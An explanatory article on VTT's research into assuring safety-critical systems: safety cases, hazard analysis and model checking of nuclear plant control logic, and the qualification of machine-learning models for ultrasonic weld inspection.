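# VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland: research on assuring AI in safety-critical systems

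## Safety cases and the difficulty of fitting machine learning into them

VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland is the Finnish state's applied research company. Part of its work concerns safety-critical systems, such as nuclear reactor controls and self-steering ships, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Anyone who wants to run such a system has to show, often to a regulator, that it is safe enough. VTT's engineers develop methods for building that argument and for checking other people's. These methods were developed for equipment that follows rules written by its engineers, and they are poorly suited to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

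VTT had 2,349 employees and total revenue of EUR 309 million in 2025, according to its *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026). About EUR 100 million of that was a government grant. Most of the rest was net turnover, 64% of which came from the public sector. Finnish law requires the company to be independent and impartial. More than 200 of its staff are experts in nuclear energy or radioactive waste, according to its *Nuclear energy* page.

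Much of the nuclear work runs through national research programmes. *Challenges for a TSO supporting both the regulator and industry* (Puska, 2014) explains that these programmes are based on Finland's Nuclear Energy Act, and that their formal duty is to ensure the regulator can find the competence and tools it needs within the country (a TSO is a technical support organisation). VTT led the 2015 to 2018 programme, SAFIR2018, according to its *The Finnish Research Programme on Nuclear Power Plant Safety 2015*, and carried out research in the next one, SAFIR2022. According to VTT, the SAFIR2022 management board included VTT, several universities, the responsible ministry, the nuclear regulator STUK and the power companies Fortum, TVO and Fennovoima. The current programme, SAFER2028, began in 2023 and also covers nuclear waste. VTT's *New national research programme supports safe use of nuclear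 energy in Finland* (2022) put its funding at more than EUR 10 million a year, and named a deputy director of STUK as chair of the management team and VTT as coordinator of the administration.

VTT therefore works for both the regulator and the industry. STUK hires it to review safety analyses, and plant owners hire it to prepare or check theirs. Puska, who worked at VTT, gave an economic reason for this. STUK needs a wide range of expertise, but mostly when a plant applies for a licence or modernises, which is too little steady work to keep the experts in place. VTT tries to protect its independence by not using the same analyses, people, equipment or software for both sides. If it reviews a new plant for STUK, it does not also serve as a main adviser to the owner, and an expert who has done an analysis for one side does not do the confirming analysis for the other. The rules on equipment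 and software are weaker because they apply only where an equally reliable alternative exists, and Puska conceded that in many areas the regulator and the industry use the same tools. An error in a shared program could then go unnoticed in both the owner's analysis and the regulator's check. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, reviewed STUK in 2022 and found that it had a framework contract and rules with VTT to avoid conflicts of interest. It also noted that outside advice does not relieve STUK of its responsibility.

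### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A claim states a property that the system must have. Evidence is a fact or record, such as a test report, that everyone involved is prepared to accept. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence is sufficient to support the claim. *Structured safety case tools for nuclear facility automation* (Linnosmaa, 2016), a master's thesis for VTT, describes an argument without evidence as unfounded and evidence without an argument as unexplained. Nuclear paperwork is prone to unexplained evidence. An applicant may submit a great many pages of analyses and quality plans with little explanation of how they bear on the safety objectives.

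Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows the argument as a diagram built from six basic symbols. The examples here are for an imaginary system that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high.

| Symbol | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The system shuts the reactor down whenever pressure passes the limit |
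| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way a goal splits into smaller goals | Argue separately about sensors, logic and actuators |
| Solution | Circle | A pointer to evidence | Test report for the logic |
| Context | Rounded box | Conditions in which the claim holds | Full-power operation at one named plant |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the argument relies on without proving | Staff calibrate the sensors every year |
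| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a goal or strategy | Each part has its own ways of failing |

Two kinds of line connect the elements. A filled arrowhead means that the lower element supports the upper one, and a hollow arrowhead attaches context, assumptions and justifications. Engineers start at the top by stating the main goal, then choose a strategy, write the sub-goals and continue until evidence can support each remaining goal directly. A reviewer can then ask what supports any given goal.

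The term "safety case" has several meanings in the field, and Linnosmaa distinguished three. The *nuclear safety case* is all the material a plant owner keeps for managing safety, including system descriptions, hazard analyses and operating practices. The *safety demonstration* is the part of that material containing the reasoning from evidence to claims. A *structured safety case* is a safety demonstration written in a defined notation such as GSN.

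The distinction is useful because a plant can have a very large nuclear safety case but a thin safety demonstration. Valkonen, Tommila and colleagues suggested in *Safety demonstration of nuclear I&C* (2016) that this happens. (I&C, or instrumentation and control, is the sensors, logic and actuators that monitor and run a plant.) The safety analysis reports that Finnish owners submit are traditionally running text with references to other documents, and in the experience of Valkonen and colleagues they contain limited explicit justification. STUK's guides required justification but gave no detailed rules for how to argue.

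It is less clear whether diagrams would fix this. Valkonen and colleagues favoured more structure but acknowledged a debate about the usefulness of structured safety cases, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. One danger is that a team collects whatever evidence is convenient and then builds an argument around it. Linnosmaa passed on advice to prevent this by deciding on the claims and the evidence they need during planning, before the checking starts. Linnosmaa also tried five tools for drawing structured safety cases and judged none fit for large-scale use on nuclear control systems. The tools handled the drawing reasonably well but gave little help with planning, reviewing and managing a case, and all presented large systems poorly.

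### The V-model and the missing specification

The evidence in a safety case for software comes mostly from how engineers developed and tested it, a process usually drawn as a V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from hazards to safety requirements, then to the software architecture, the design of each unit and finally the code. They then work up the right arm, testing each unit against its design, the assembled units against the architecture and the finished software against the safety requirements. Every test checks a particular requirement, and every safety requirement exists because of a hazard, so an assessor can trace a hazard forward to the tests or a test back to a hazard.

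This works when engineers can write down the behaviour they want. For example, a reactor might have to shut down when two of its four pressure sensors read above a limit. Engineers can state that rule in one line and derive tests from it. For logic of this sort, they can also use model checking, an exhaustive computer search for any case that breaks the rule.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the consequences of using machine learning under the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. Building on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they observed that the left arm of the standard's V model assumes a full specification of each component. With machine learning, a training set replaces the specification, and it is always incomplete because it holds only some of the inputs the component will meet. Training also doesn't count as verification.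 A well-trained model agrees with its examples because it was trained to, and this agreement is little evidence of how it will handle other inputs.

For some tasks, a complete specification may be impossible in principle. Nobody has a complete set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers use machine learning to recognise one. Salay and colleagues pointed out that engineers can still state the top-level requirement ("identify pedestrians"), connect it to a hazard, and specify what data the training and test sets must contain. Engineers can also add partial rules, such as treating any detection of a pedestrian taller than nine feet as false. But they cannot fully trace the requirement to the behaviour of the trained model, so they have to cover the gap with statistics or with protection from outside the model. For protection, Salay and colleagues suggested using several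 recognisers with different training sets, whose disagreement gives a warning, and a "safety envelope" that restricts the model to choosing among actions already known to be safe.

### VTT's 2020 study of machine learning

In October 2020, Linnosmaa, Tikka and colleagues examined this problem for the Finnish nuclear industry in *Machine learning in safety critical industry domains*. The small study, done for SAFIR2022, consisted of a short literature review and some informal meetings. It listed twelve challenges, nine of which cite Salay and colleagues. Linnosmaa and colleagues believed that other safety-critical industries would face the same problems as carmakers. That seems likely for specification, because Salay and colleagues had noted that aerospace standards are based on the same assumption, but the Finnish study did not test this belief on a nuclear system.

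Five of the challenges concern specification and traceability, including the broken trace itself and the problem of structure. Assessors understand a complex system by taking it apart, and methods such as fault tree analysis depend on this. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no stable parts to examine, and Salay and colleagues advised against using machine learning in that way. Software standards also assume conventional programming languages. In machine learning, the data scientists who select and clean the data are in effect writing requirements. The remaining two challenges are new hazards and new faults. People may trust an automated function too much and stop watching it, which is a hazard even when nothing malfunctions. Linnosmaa and colleagues wrote that machine learning faults can cause new failure modes. This goes a little further than their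 source, Salay and colleagues, who concluded that the faults are partly new but the failure is the ordinary one, a wrong output for some input.

Another five concern data and generalisation: unrepresentative training data, overfitting (a model learns accidental details of its examples), spurious correlations, uncertain error rates and training that gives a different result each time. The last undermines old evidence, because a retrained model may differ internally from the one the assessors examined. This is one reason to use frozen models, which stop learning before approval.

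The uncertainty about error rates is probably the hardest for a safety case to handle. A model with 97% accuracy will sometimes fail, and the 97% is itself an estimate from a finite sample. A component that fails on a fraction *p* of demands has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 0.05, which requires about 3/*p* tests. A target of one failure in 10,000 demands therefore needs about 30,000 tests with no failures, all drawn from the conditions of real use. If those conditions later change, the result no longer holds.

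Nuclear safety equipment rarely fails, which makes this worse because a model that predicts faults needs records of faults. Linnosmaa and colleagues described a paper on fault prediction for nuclear plants that demonstrated its method on a NASA turbofan engine dataset, for lack of suitable plant data. Simulators can supply artificial examples of rare events, but the safety case then needs a further argument that the simulator is accurate for those events, which have the fewest real records to compare against.

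Opacity is another challenge. More powerful models tend to be harder to interpret, so an assessor cannot read one as an engineer reads code, and has less reason to be confident that it does what its developers intended. The last of the twelve challenges is security. An attacker can slip false examples into the training data or craft inputs that a trained model misjudges, and models can also leak confidential data or contain backdoors. Poisoned training data is especially problematic for a safety case because it corrupts the evidence before testing starts.

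### What the nuclear organisations wanted

The other half of the study consisted of informal meetings with STUK, TVO, Fortum and Fennovoima, which was then designing a new plant. Most of the participants were nuclear engineers with little background in machine learning. All four organisations wanted help managing requirements, which can run to tens of thousands for a complex design, and thought language-processing software might sort and label them. They were also interested in predicting equipment faults, where some systems were already in use with good results, and in supporting control room operators, for instance by working out what started a fast-moving accident. None of the proposed applications would have a learned component shut down a reactor by itself.

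The participants thought that machine learning should be acceptable if the algorithms and data are validated and the development process is good. They also felt that AI was unlikely to reduce safety while humans still make the decisions. The second opinion seems too optimistic, because the study's own list of challenges includes operators trusting a system too much. The participants disagreed about how likely that was. Linnosmaa and colleagues pooled most of the comments, so it is hard to tell what STUK would accept. They did no experiment or demonstration case, and they recommended a more specific application as further work. The study is best read as a list of questions that would have to be answered in a safety case.

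In the same month, VTT published a companion study by Kortelainen, Zeb and Ailisto, *Artificial intelligence for the support of regulator decision making*. It drew on expert discussions and a small workshop, and proposed research on organising safety knowledge, on engineering design and on detecting faults in plant data. The study covers AI as an office and analysis tool for people who assess safety, so it adds little on how to approve a component built with machine learning.

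### Standards since 2020

In 2020 Linnosmaa and colleagues could say only that standards bodies, including a new international subcommittee on AI, had started work. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) now offers guidance, but sets no requirements, on AI inside safety functions and on conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the page for the first part from the German standards body DIN, says they are for use with existing functional safety standards. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

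Work on road vehicles is further along. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024, and *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a road-sign detector. The example shows how engineers can restore much of the traceability that Salay and colleagues found broken. They start with the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, then use that limit, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement that the learned component correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. From this they set requirements for the data, then prepare the datasets and tests, and each step supplies part of the safety argument.

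Engineers can test whether a detector reaches a 95% detection rate, which makes that a better requirement than "identify stop signs". But that rate keeps the vehicle safe only if the misses are scattered. A detector that misses one frame in twenty at random will still detect every sign in time. Another detector could reach the same average while missing every frame of a faded or half-hidden sign, and the vehicle could then drive past it without stopping. Engineers therefore still have to show which signs the detector misses, and they need the right examples in the test data to do so.

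## Verifying digital control systems in nuclear plants

Engineers can fully specify what a nuclear plant's control logic must do, which they cannot do for a road-sign detector, but the logic is still hard to check. Finland's four older reactors started up between 1977 and 1982, and their owners have been replacing ageing controls with software, which can do more and therefore go wrong in more ways. VTT developed methods for checking such systems in two projects, SAUNA (2015–2018) and SEAMLES (February 2023 to January 2026). SEAMLES focused on hazard analysis and model checking for plants that are modernising their controls, according to VTT's *Systems Engineering approaches for managing the life cycle of I&C systems*. Both projects dealt with conventional logic rather than learned components.

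### Organising the evidence

*Integrated safety assessment and justification of nuclear power plant automation (SAUNA)* (Pakonen, Alanen and colleagues, 2019) describes a transparent safety demonstration as one aim of SAUNA. To this end, Alanen, Linnosmaa and Tommila (2017) defined the kinds of record a project should keep and the links between them in *Conformity assessment data model*. They wanted engineers to store each record once, in a shared database, instead of copying it into many documents.

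The researchers tried the model on a control system for cooling spent fuel, which had two redundant cooling loops and an emergency water tank. The table follows one requirement through the records.

| Record | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder requirement | STUK's guide calls for diversity, so that one shared fault cannot disable every safety system |
| System requirement | Redundant control systems use different technologies |
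| Design element | A model of the cooling control system's architecture |
| Determination | A program checks the architecture model against the diversity rule |
| Evidence | The program's report and log, and a record that the program itself is qualified |
| Claim | The control system meets the diversity requirement |
| Criterion | The reviewer's condition for accepting the claim |
| Decision | The reviewer accepts the claim |

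The reviewer writes the criterion and the decision, and the supplier's side provides the rest. A reviewer can trace a claim back to the program run that supports it, the design that the program examined and the passage in STUK's guide where the chain starts. If the requirement changes, the reviewer can use the same links to find which designs, tests and claims need another look. Alanen and colleagues specified that the criterion must come from the stakeholder requirements, because otherwise the reviewer would be adding a requirement that the supplier never had a chance to design for.

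The trial covered only one requirement, and even then Alanen and colleagues found it hard to decide which records belonged in the supplier's part and which in the reviewer's. They warned that engineers would go back to ordinary documents if the software for handling the records was poor. That worry is reasonable, since the safety case tools in Linnosmaa's trial worked badly on large systems. A more basic limit is that the links start from requirements. If nobody has thought of a hazard, there is no requirement for it, and a reviewer will find nothing missing from the records.

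### Finding the hazards

Traditional hazard analysis mostly looks for parts that could break. Digital systems can also cause accidents when every part works as designed, because the parts interact in unexpected ways. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for these interactions by treating safety as a control problem. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) divides the method into four steps. The example here is a simplified feedwater system, which pumps water into a reactor vessel to replace the water that leaves as steam.

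1. *Define the purpose.* Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent those hazards. One loss is damage to the fuel, the hazard is too little water in the vessel, and the constraint is a minimum water level.
2. *Model the control structure.* They draw a diagram with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Operators command a digital controller, which commands the pumps and valves, and sensors report the water level back.
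3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. One answer is that the controller reduces the feedwater while the vessel is losing water.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* They work out how this could happen. When pressure drops, steam bubbles in the vessel expand and push up the measured level even though the amount of water is falling. A controller that relied on the level alone would cut the feedwater at the wrong moment, although nothing had broken.

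TVO, which owns the Olkiluoto plant, provided a real digital feedwater system as a case study. *Applying priority informed STPA to a nuclear I&C system* (2024) reports that 18 control actions led to more than 140 unsafe control actions and 400 loss scenarios. STPA has no built-in way to rank the scenarios. It also assumes the worst case and ignores existing safeguards, as Berger explains, so the plant may already be well protected against some of them. The researchers tried ranking the scenarios with a risk priority number, which usually multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They found it useful for screening, but it depends on likelihood estimates, which are hard to make for software.

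Loss scenarios improve safety only if someone acts on them, so Berger, King and Pakonen (2025) proposed adding a fifth step to STPA in *Integrating STPA to NPP Systems Engineering Processes*. Analysts turn each scenario into a system requirement, link it to a way of reducing the risk and name a person to follow it up. Berger's guide already included writing safety requirements at the end of the fourth step, so the main additions are the follow-up and the links to plant documents and regulations. The new requirements can then enter the V-model, and they could also fill the first rows of the SAUNA data model.

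An STPA diagram shows operators as controllers but gives little indication of why a trained person would give a dangerous command. Berger, Karadeniz and King (2026), in *Applying H-STPA on a nuclear I&C system*, addressed this with an extension called "Engineering for Humans", or H-STPA. They interviewed experienced operators about what might lead someone to unsafely use two manual commands in the feedwater system of a Finnish plant. Such an interview might reveal, for example, that operators expect the new system to resume automatic control by itself because the old one did.

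The interviews produced 15 additional loss scenarios for just two commands, with more detail about the circumstances. This suggests that operators know about risks that analysts would not find from the diagram. But the additions lengthen an already long list, and the number of scenarios doesn't show how many matter. Interviews also can't reveal reasons that operators aren't aware of.

### Checking the logic

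Once engineers have a requirement and a logic design, they can begin model checking. The analyst models the logic and writes the requirement as a formula. If a search of the model finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that caused it, called a counterexample.

Consider an invented system that shuts down, or "trips", a reactor. Three channels measure the pressure, and the trip should come on when at least two of them read high. It then latches, which means that it stays on after the pressure falls until an operator presses reset. The logic runs in short cycles, and an engineer might write this rule for each one:

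*trip now = (two channels high now OR trip on in the last cycle) AND reset not pressed now*

The trip must be on whenever at least two channels read high, a condition called "demand" here. In temporal logic, the usual language for such requirements, this is written G (demand → trip), where G means "in every cycle".

The design passes the obvious tests. The trip comes on when two channels go high, stays on when they drop and goes off when the operator presses reset. A model checker could nevertheless return this counterexample:

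| Cycle | Channels high | Reset pressed | Trip needed | Trip on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | No | No |
| 2 | None | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

If the operator is holding reset down when the pressure rises, or the button has stuck, the reactor does not trip. The repair is to make the demand override the reset:

*trip now = two channels high now OR (trip on in the last cycle AND reset not pressed now)*

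The four yes/no inputs have 16 possible combinations in each cycle, so five cycles allow 16⁵ = 1,048,576 input sequences. Testing them all would be possible, but each further cycle multiplies the number by 16. A model checker avoids this growth by examining the states the system can be in. This system stores only whether the trip was on, so it has two states. Pairing each state with each of the 16 input combinations gives 32 cases, which cover every cycle of every sequence, however long. None of the 32 cases breaks the requirement in the repaired design, which proves that the model always meets it.

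This flaw is easier to find than most real ones. In about 76% of the five-cycle sequences, reset is pressed during a cycle when two channels are high, so random testing would reveal the flaw almost immediately. A tester who tried only the intended uses could still miss it, because nobody is supposed to press reset before a trip.

### Flaws in real designs

VTT has found similar mistakes in industry. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* presents 22 of them, simplified to hide where they came from. In one, pressing the acknowledge button before an alarm condition arose suppressed the alarm, which stayed off even after the button was released. The original model for this example had 65 logic blocks and about 4.9 × 10²¹ reachable states. In another, a trip failed if its condition was already present when the logic started up, because a memory block began in the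 wrong state.

Even very small designs can contain errors. *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking* (Pakonen, 2021) describes a two-block design that should start a function for up to a minute when a certain condition appears. If the condition appeared briefly and then returned permanently exactly one minute later, the function gave a very short pulse and then did nothing. Model checking found the problem in 0.04 seconds. The designers had used this pattern in several places.

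*Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports that VTT had found 66 confirmed design issues in Finnish nuclear projects by 2020. The projects were the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor (where VTT worked for STUK), the control system renewal at Fortum's Loviisa plant, and the early design of Fennovoima's planned Hanhikivi 1. A third of the issues (22) involved spurious actuation, in which equipment acts when it should not. Testing can't easily rule this out, because testers mostly check that a function works when needed. In five cases the logic froze permanently. Around 30% of the issues depended on millisecond timing that a test rig may be unable to reproduce, and a similar share involved operators or maintenance staff doing something ill-advised or mistimed.

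Most of these designs had already gone through conventional checking, so the 66 issues are good evidence that model checking finds problems other methods miss. They are weaker evidence about how much safer the plants became, because the possible effects VTT identified ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function, and the total doesn't show how many flaws remain. Some findings led to changes, including to Loviisa's reactor trip system. STUK also found harmless defects useful as a sign of how well the supplier's development process was working.

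Most of the searches for which Pakonen gives times took under ten seconds on an ordinary processor. Analysts do the slower work of turning diagrams into models, writing the formulas and interpreting counterexamples. VTT and Fortum developed a graphical program, MODCHK, that helps by replaying each counterexample on the logic diagram. Pakonen considered the debate over whether the benefits justify the cost long settled, but gave no figures for the analysts' time.

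### The Olkiluoto renewal

In 2020 TVO began a project called DIMA to replace selected control systems in Olkiluoto 1 and 2, mostly with software. Pakonen, Tuominen and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Safety Assessment Methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP I&C Renewal Project DIMA*, describe two ways VTT checked the design.

VTT applied model checking first to the functional diagrams used as input to the design, and then to the detailed logic that Westinghouse Electric Sweden developed. Checking the diagrams first is useful because if a supplier implements a faulty diagram correctly, comparing the finished logic with the diagram will show no error. The analyses found several issues of the same kinds as in VTT's earlier projects, including spurious actuation, contradictory commands, frozen logic and wrong responses to inputs.

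The other check concerned defence in depth, the principle that a plant has successive levels of protection, each taking over if the one before it fails. This works only if a fault cannot spread between levels. VTT described the overall control architecture in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of systems and their relationships that a computer can search, and searched it for connections that broke the rules on independence. VTT found violations between levels of defence and between safety classes.

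These violations were not necessarily design errors, because full independence is impossible in practice. As Alanen and colleagues had noted, the levels have to share some field devices and information. TVO analysed each violation and showed that a failure spreading through it could not have unacceptable consequences for the plant. A reviewer of the safety case therefore has to examine TVO's analyses as well as VTT's search. Pakonen, the analyst, wrote the paper with staff from TVO, the customer, so it is not an outside evaluation.

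### What the proof covers

VTT advertises model checking as "100% exhaustive against the stated requirements". If an analyst forgets to state a requirement, the search cannot report that the design breaks it. In one of Pakonen's examples, a valve command switched on and off repeatedly when an operator held a button down too long. The analyst wrote a requirement against this only after a related problem in a research case study had suggested it could happen.

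Analysts can partly compensate for missing requirements, though they cannot guarantee a complete list. Checking one requirement sometimes exposes a flaw in a neighbouring function, and VTT found one faulty set point while checking a requirement that did not directly concern it. Pakonen found that a fairly small number of formula patterns cover much of what analysts need, which makes it easier to go through them systematically. STPA can supply more requirements, since an unsafe control action such as "the operator presses reset while the pressure is high" translates directly into something to check.

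The proof also applies only to the model, not to the equipment in the plant. An error in the model may produce a false counterexample, which a review can catch, or hide a real flaw, which is harder to notice. VTT's industrial projects up to 2021 modelled the logic as if it ran on perfect hardware. VTT and Aalto University have since shown that analysts can add single hardware failures to those models with negligible extra computing time, partly by using the symmetry between redundant channels. Adding communication delays was much more demanding.

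VTT's models also leave out the physical plant, so a measured temperature can jump further in one cycle than it could in reality. Such inputs contributed to 14 of the 66 issues, and it would be fair to discount some of these. But leaving out the plant makes a successful proof stronger, because a design that never gives contradictory commands under arbitrary inputs will not give them under realistic ones either.

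The main technical obstacle is the number of states to check. Every additional yes/no memory can double that number, and the model with the oscillating valve command had about 2.6 × 10⁶¹ reachable states. Programs such as NuSMV, which VTT uses, represent large sets of states together instead of listing each one. When this is still too slow, analysts use bounded model checking, which searches only up to a chosen number of steps. Any flaw it finds is a real flaw in the model, but finding none doesn't rule out a failure that takes more steps. VTT found seven of the 66 issues with bounded searches.

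### Fixed logic around a learned component

Engineers could use model checking on a system with a learned component by treating the component as they already treat the plant, as a source of arbitrary inputs. For example, a trained model might calculate how much feedwater to pump, while fixed logic limits that amount and switches to a conventional controller if the water level leaves a safe range. An analyst can let the trained model's output take any value in any cycle and search for a sequence of outputs that makes the limiter or the switch fail. If there is none, the protective logic works as required whatever the trained model outputs.

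This would be a good use of the method, because switching logic tends to need memories, delays and operator buttons. Pakonen found memory blocks in 65% of the designs with issues, and delays in the same proportion. The proof would not show that the trained model performs well, since a model that constantly triggered the backup would also pass. The proof also requires the fixed logic to have its own reliable way to detect danger. A water level sensor provides that for feedwater, but a vehicle that relies on a trained model to detect pedestrians may have no separate measurement to check the model against.

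STPA is easier to apply to learned components. Analysts can place such a component in the control structure and ask which of its outputs would be dangerous, even if they don't know how it produces them. They can then require protection against those outputs or limit how often they may occur.

Model checking cannot establish that the trained model itself is correct, because there is no complete specification to check it against. Engineers can use it to check partial rules, such as a maximum output. But evidence that a model finds cracks in ultrasonic data, for example, has to come from trials on components with known flaws.

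## Qualifying a trained model for nuclear inspection

Nuclear plant owners regularly use non-destructive testing to check pipes and welds for cracks without cutting them open. In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends sound into the metal and records the echoes, and a crack produces an extra echo. Austenitic stainless steel welds, which are common in the industry, also return echoes from their own structure, so a simple rule such as reporting every echo above a set loudness works badly. Inspectors instead learn over years to recognise the patterns that cracks make. Nobody can write complete rules for reading these echoes, so the job suits a learned component.

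Inspectors' results vary a great deal. The usual measure is probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Inspections often have to show a 90% probability of detection with 95% statistical confidence. Engineers write the smallest crack size that meets this requirement as a90/95, called the "detectable size" here. *Virtual round robin*, by Virkkunen, Koskinen and Jessen-Juhler, describes a trial in which 12 inspectors analysed recorded data. Their detectable sizes ranged from 1.2 to 7.0 mm, which gives a measured human standard for a trained model to meet.

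### Making 20,000 images from three cracks

Training data is the main difficulty. Samples with real cracks are rare and may be radioactively contaminated, and realistic mock-ups are expensive. Virkkunen and Koskinen (2019), in *Flaw Detection in Ultrasonic Data Using Deep Learning*, tried to get around this by making many images from a few cracks. Virkkunen worked at Aalto University and Koskinen at VTT. They used one weld in a stainless steel pipe, in which the Finnish company Trueflaw had made three fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. The method had four steps:

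1. They scanned the weld and used Trueflaw's software to separate each crack's echoes from the background.
2. They removed the cracks from the scan, which left an image of a clean weld.
3. They pasted the crack echoes back in at different places, often weakened to imitate smaller cracks. This assumes that the strength of an echo is what matters most for detection.
4. They also copied pieces of clean weld from one place to another, so that the model could not succeed just by noticing signs of editing.

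This gave 20,000 images for training a convolutional network, which searches for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. The network was based on VGG16, a standard image recognition design, with an extra first layer that kept the strength of the echoes and discarded their frequency. The inspectors' data had also lost most of its frequency information, so the network had no advantage over them in that respect.

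On 100 new images, about half of them with cracks, the network found every crack, the smallest being 0.9 mm, and made no false calls (reports of a flaw where there is none). In an earlier test on similar data, most inspectors had detectable sizes between 1 and 2.5 mm. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) added a direct comparison. The network and three experienced VTT inspectors analysed the same 200 images, 86 of which contained cracks. The network again found every crack, while the inspectors' detectable sizes were 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm.

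The comparison makes the network look better than the evidence supports. The 0.9 mm figure is the size of the smallest crack in the test, not a measured detection limit. The usual statistical method needs some misses to fit a curve, so the researchers added 30 imaginary misses of zero-sized cracks to every set of results.

A more serious problem is that every crack image used in training and testing came from the same three cracks. The result shows that the network could recognise those cracks in noise, but not that it could find others. Virkkunen and Koskinen warned against using the network in its existing form for real inspections, and Virkkunen and colleagues pointed out that one standard for such trials requires 30 cracks. They first called the performance "superhuman", then changed this to "human-level" in the journal version. Trueflaw also supplied the initial network, so the study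 was not independent of the company behind the technology.

### Flaws the model has not seen

In *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection* (2021), Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues ran a harder test by leaving some flaws out of the training data. Their mock-up of a weld between two different metals contained five solidification cracks, which form as a weld cools, and one notch cut by electrical discharge. They trained the same type of network on different selections of these flaws and tested each version on all of them.

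| Flaws used in training | Detectable size |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 mm cracks | 1.05 mm |
| 6 mm notch | 2.55 mm |
| 6 mm crack and 6 mm notch | 3.45 mm |
| 17 and 26 mm cracks | 7.65 mm |

The networks were much better at detecting flaws that were larger than those in their training data than flaws that were smaller. This is useful because large flaws are the most dangerous. But size was not the only factor. The network trained on the two largest cracks reliably found the 6 mm crack but missed most images of the 6 mm notch.

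Simulated flaws were a poor substitute for real ones as training data. A network trained only on simple simulations made 131 false calls and missed flaws of every type, including some of the largest. Human inspectors also train on simple artificial flaws, but they can work out how a real crack would differ.

Koskinen and colleagues also found that an early version of the network had learned the pattern of the weld itself instead of the flaws. They had scanned only one weld, so the background was the same in every image. They fixed this by showing the network smaller sections, which made the background vary. Without that change, the network could have scored well in testing and then failed on any other weld.

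### ENIQ's qualification procedure

In October 2019, VTT published a survey of power companies, inspection firms, qualification bodies and authorities for the SAFIR2022 programme. The qualification bodies thought the existing European framework was flexible enough for an inspection system with a learned component. The inspection firms were interested in using such models but thought that developing them was outside their expertise.

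That framework comes from ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, which is led by power companies. The framework requires an independent panel, called the qualification body, to assess an inspection system before use. The panel examines a technical justification, which is a document setting out all the evidence that the inspection works, and usually also practical trials on test pieces with deliberate flaws. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also known as Recommended Practice 13, adapts this procedure to trained models. VTT helped produce the ultrasonic research that Recommended Practice 13 cites, but none of the eight listed contributors worked for VTT. Virkkunen is listed as a representative of Trueflaw.

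ENIQ distinguishes four ways of using a model and concludes that all of them require qualification.

| Use of the model | Work left to the human analyst | Reason to qualify the model |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | Analyses all the data independently | The model's results may still influence the analyst |
| Alerts | Analyses all the data, with suspicious areas marked | The marks influence the analyst |
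| Filter | Analyses only the areas the model flags | Nobody checks the areas it passes |
| Full automation | None | Every part of the analysis depends on the model |

A useless model could do harm even as a second check on a person's full analysis. According to ENIQ, an analyst who knows that a model will also check the data may be biased by it, so the two analyses may not stay independent in practice. VTT's 2020 list of challenges included the same worry about overtrust.

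Before qualification, developers must freeze the model so that it no longer learns, and give it a version number. The qualification body can then treat it like any other software package. ENIQ does not expect developers to justify every parameter, which would be infeasible for a network with many thousands of them.

Developers fit the model on a training set and check it during development on a test set that doesn't overlap with the training set. The qualification body designs and controls a third set, which it uses only for qualification. According to ENIQ, the independence of these sets can strongly affect performance. By that standard, new images of a crack are weak test data if the training set already includes images of that crack.

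For a conventional inspection, engineers can often test a few worst-case flaws and use physics to argue that the method would also find easier ones. This is harder with a trained model, as the missed notches show, so ENIQ expects the technical justification to rely more on experiments. Developers have to describe the algorithm and its possible failures, show that the training data covers the flaws in question, and disclose any artificial data. They also have to estimate how much the results would change with different training data and show that the model has not merely memorised its examples.

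Qualification normally uses open trials, in which the flaws are known, to test the procedure, and blind trials to test the people. For a trained model, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for both purposes, because the operator matters less and the trial has to be independent of the model's development. Any analysts who remain in the process still take their own blind test. The pass mark might be finding every flaw at or above the target size. The trial can also include types of flaw that were rare in the training data, and smaller flaws to show how much margin the model has.

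Most of the metal in a plant has no flaws, so an inspection has far more opportunities for false calls than for misses. If a model performs worse on unfamiliar data, ENIQ expects the first sign to be a rise in false calls.

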